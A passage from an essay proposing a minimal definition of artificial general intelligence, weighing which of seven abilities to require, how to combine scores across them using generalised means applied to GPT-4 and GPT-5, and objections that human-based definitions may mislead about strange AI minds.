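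| Learning and keeping skills | Physical skills, but hardly any facts | Yes | No | Within a session, and afterwards through saved notes |
| Carrying through tasks that take days | No | Only with an adult's help | No | Often in software, less reliably elsewhere |
| Everyday knowledge | Yes, though it goes out of date | Mostly | No | Yes |
| Handling other people | Yes, within one meeting | Mostly | No | In conversation, with little evidence over months |
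| Knowing its limits | Varies between patients | Partly | No | Unreliable |

The definition should require that people don't supply the system's abilities. Without this rule, a construction firm would seem to have everything on the list, because its staff answer letters, solve new problems, train apprentices and spend years on a bridge. If the firm counted, so would a chatbot that secretly passed every difficult question to a person. A hundred AI agents working together could still qualify as one system under this rule.

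### Every ability, or most of them?

Psychiatrists diagnose major depression when a patient has at least five of nine listed symptoms over the same two weeks, including low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. Requiring all nine would exclude many people who are plainly depressed. But if any five were enough, a restless, exhausted person who slept, ate and concentrated badly might be diagnosed without feeling low. So the diagnosis has a core of two symptoms, at least one of which must be present, and the other seven form a cluster in which no single symptom is essential.

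General intelligence seems to work the same way. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a system which fails completely at long-term memory or perception can't be general, however high its average score. That rule would make sense for a machine that has to work alone, but it would deny general intelligence to Molaison, who had an above-average IQ. David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and doesn't think such deficits rule out general intelligence.

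Communication isn't strictly necessary either, since S.A., the man with severe aphasia, could find hidden rules in lists of numbers but couldn't speak in sentences. Solving unfamiliar problems seems to be the hardest ability to do without. A system that had vast knowledge and conversed politely but couldn't solve anything new would be more like a talking encyclopedia than a general intelligence. GPT-4 came close to that pattern, scoring much higher for knowledge than for on-the-spot reasoning.

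It is therefore reasonable to require a system to have at least four of the seven abilities, including this one. Molaison passes because he could also communicate, knew everyday things and got on with people. The eight-year-old passes too, which fits Chen and colleagues' view that children, average adults and Einstein all have general intelligence at different levels.

### What to leave out

The definition leaves out phenomenal consciousness because nobody can test for it, and a system could pass or fail on all seven abilities whether or not it has experiences. Emotion has a stronger claim to inclusion. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient, Elliot, whose IQ remained high after brain tumour surgery but who felt little and could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some documents. His case suggests that people need feelings to set priorities. But a machine that couldn't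 set priorities would fail at tasks lasting several days, so the list already covers the problem without requiring a particular solution.

Chen and colleagues argue that a system needn't choose its own goals, because an oracle that only answers questions could still be intelligent. Will Conner, another commenter at Daily Nous, thinks this argument is too hasty. He finds it plausible that a general intelligence must transfer knowledge between areas, form new goals when it meets new situations, and pursue them flexibly. We would suspect a medical problem in an adult who never did anything without a prompt. Much of Conner's point is about smaller goals that serve a larger one, which can come from someone else. Carrying out a long task already requires a system to set these smaller goals. For example, a system redecorating a bathroom has to decide for itself to find another plumber when the first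 one cancels.

The argument for requiring a body is that much of adult life is physical, so a system that can't carry a chair or cook a meal is missing a large part of it. Chen and colleagues reply that Stephen Hawking's intelligence didn't depend on moving. Conner objects that Hawking still had a body, and that people who emphasise bodies usually care about acting in an environment and adjusting to what happens, rather than the body itself. A program can do this on a computer by running a command and reading the error message. A minimal definition should therefore require feedback but not a body. The drawback is that meeting this definition wouldn't show whether a system could make coffee.

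The same reasoning applies to the senses. The DeepMind researchers say a system may not need every kind of perception to behave intelligently, although each is likely to help.

Expert skill matters to anyone who wants AI to cure diseases, and some older tests required it. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, describes Goertzel's "robot college student test", in which a robot has to enrol at a university, take classes like a human student and earn a degree, which many adults have not done. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that it is misguided to call an educated adult general, because such a person can't play chess like a grandmaster or write a symphony like Beethoven. As with Magnus Carlsen's chess, though, the person lacks depth rather than range.

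Speed matters in some jobs. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* gives the examples of a self-driving car, which has to spot a hazard in time, and a system that takes six hours to book a flight. But Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues treat speed as a possible product of general intelligence, not a defining quality. Hawking was still highly intelligent late in life, when he could write only a word or two a minute. The simplest solution is to count speed only where a task has a deadline. A system can take its time over a riddle, but one that takes an hour to reply in conversation will be bad at dealing with people.

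The argument for requiring human-like methods comes from Tim Maudlin's imaginary table of ready-made replies, which would give good answers without any thought. Morris and colleagues argue against this requirement in *Position* (2023), the paper that set out their levels of AGI. Language models succeeded without learning as people do, which suggests to them that AGI doesn't require brain-like processes. The DeepMind framework tries to avoid the question by describing only what a system can do, but its entry on reasoning typically excludes automatic pattern matching, which is a condition on how the system works. A good compromise is to exclude stored answers by testing with new problems, and otherwise to accept any method.

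### Definitions that exclude most people

Microsoft describes AGI as matching human performance at all tasks, and Google as matching humans at most cognitive tasks. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out that "human" could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average. If it means the best person, no human qualifies. *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* argues that such definitions sound modest because they mention humans, but require genius. It proposes a graded set of terms. "Baby AGI" solves new problems well within the human range, even if below average. "Weak AGI" reasons like an average person but may lack long-term memory or perception. "Strong AGI" can do everything an average person can do on a computer.

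One commenter on the post takes the opposite view, that a definition is bad if it *includes* most humans. The commenter argues that most people can't do the things that make humanity powerful, and that for years writers used "AGI" for something that could transform or destroy the world. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus makes a related complaint about Shane Legg's definition of AGI as doing better than a typical human on nearly all the cognitive tasks people typically do. He thinks this subtly redefines the term and moves the goalposts.

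Both sides have a point about how people have used the word. But if humans, the most familiar examples of general intelligence, don't meet a definition of it, that definition must describe something else, such as power or genius. People who worry about world-changing systems can call them superintelligent, or use Legg's term "full AGI".

Another commenter suggests comparing a system with the median person after a month's training. Most people don't know the rules of chess, for instance, but an AGI should be able to play a modest game. This is useful because it counts what people can learn as well as what they already know. The system should get the same training, since it also couldn't know a particular company's procedures without being taught them.

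### Average, weakest ability or typical person

The way a definition combines abilities can change the result more than the choice of model does. Fourati calculated scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5 with a family of averages that an exponent, *p*, controls:

combined score = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down further. For two scores of 100 and 25, the ordinary average is 62.5, the geometric mean (the limit as *p* approaches 0) is 50, and the harmonic mean (*p* = −1) is 40. If *p* falls without limit, the result approaches the lower score, 25.

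| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 27 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 16 |
| Harmonic mean | 0 | 0 |
| Fourati's measure, averaged over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 | 7 | 24 |

GPT-5's score of 16 depends heavily on how Fourati handled zeros. The model got zero for storing long-term memories, which would make its geometric mean zero, so he replaced every zero with one part in a million. If he had used one part in a hundred, GPT-5 would have scored about 39.

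An average is useful for checking whether a new version has improved overall, provided the list of abilities and their weights stay the same. The weakest ability is the best guide to whether a system can safely work alone, because a nurse working alone at night who is excellent at everything except noticing her own mistakes is still dangerous. Comparison with a typical person helps an employer who is choosing between using a system and hiring someone.

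None of these is right for a minimal definition. If scores on the seven abilities correlate at about 0.5, only 1 person in 8 is above the median on all of them. The threshold for each ability should therefore be a level that 95 per cent of healthy adults reach. At least 70 per cent of healthy adults would then have all seven abilities, and more than 90 per cent would have at least four, including the ability to work out unfamiliar problems.

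### The definition

An AI system has general intelligence if it can solve many kinds of unfamiliar problems without people supplying the answers, and has at least three of six other abilities: communicating in some medium, learning and retaining new skills, completing tasks that take days, using everyday knowledge, dealing with people, and recognizing roughly what it doesn't know. It has an ability if it reaches the level that nearly all healthy adults reach with ordinary instruction. A system with all seven abilities matches a healthy adult in these respects.

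Several parts of this definition are judgements: which abilities are on the list, the number four, the 95 per cent level, the choice of days instead of hours or months, and the decisions to count notes as memory and to exclude companies. Once people have settled these points, they can measure whether a system reaches the required level. Judging by the table of hard cases, leading AI models probably meet its first sentence but not yet its third.

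### An objection from strange minds

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would reject the whole exercise. The seven abilities are on the list because people need them, and people live in a tiny share of the environments that exist. In the deep sea or between the stars, almost all our plans would fail. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare blaming a language model for failing in an environment that doesn't suit it to a dolphin blaming us for our poor skills in the water. They also expect AI to combine superhuman and subhuman abilities without ever passing through a roughly humanlike stage. A system might design medicines, run power grids and break into military computers, yet fail to follow a joke or notice that a customer is upset. It would fall short of a definition based on a human adult, and people might relax when they should be worried.

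Majumdar adds that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and can't serve as the basis for a theoretical definition. It does compare a system with a particular population, but someone deciding whether a machine could replace a person needs that comparison, and a formula covering all possible environments wouldn't help.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel's worry about false reassurance is harder to answer. Requiring only four abilities reduces the problem, because a strange system can lack three and still qualify, but a strange enough one would lack more and fail to qualify. The definition doesn't measure how powerful or dangerous such a system is. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that their definition has the same limit and give dangerous systems separate names, such as "pandemic AI" for one that can engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic.
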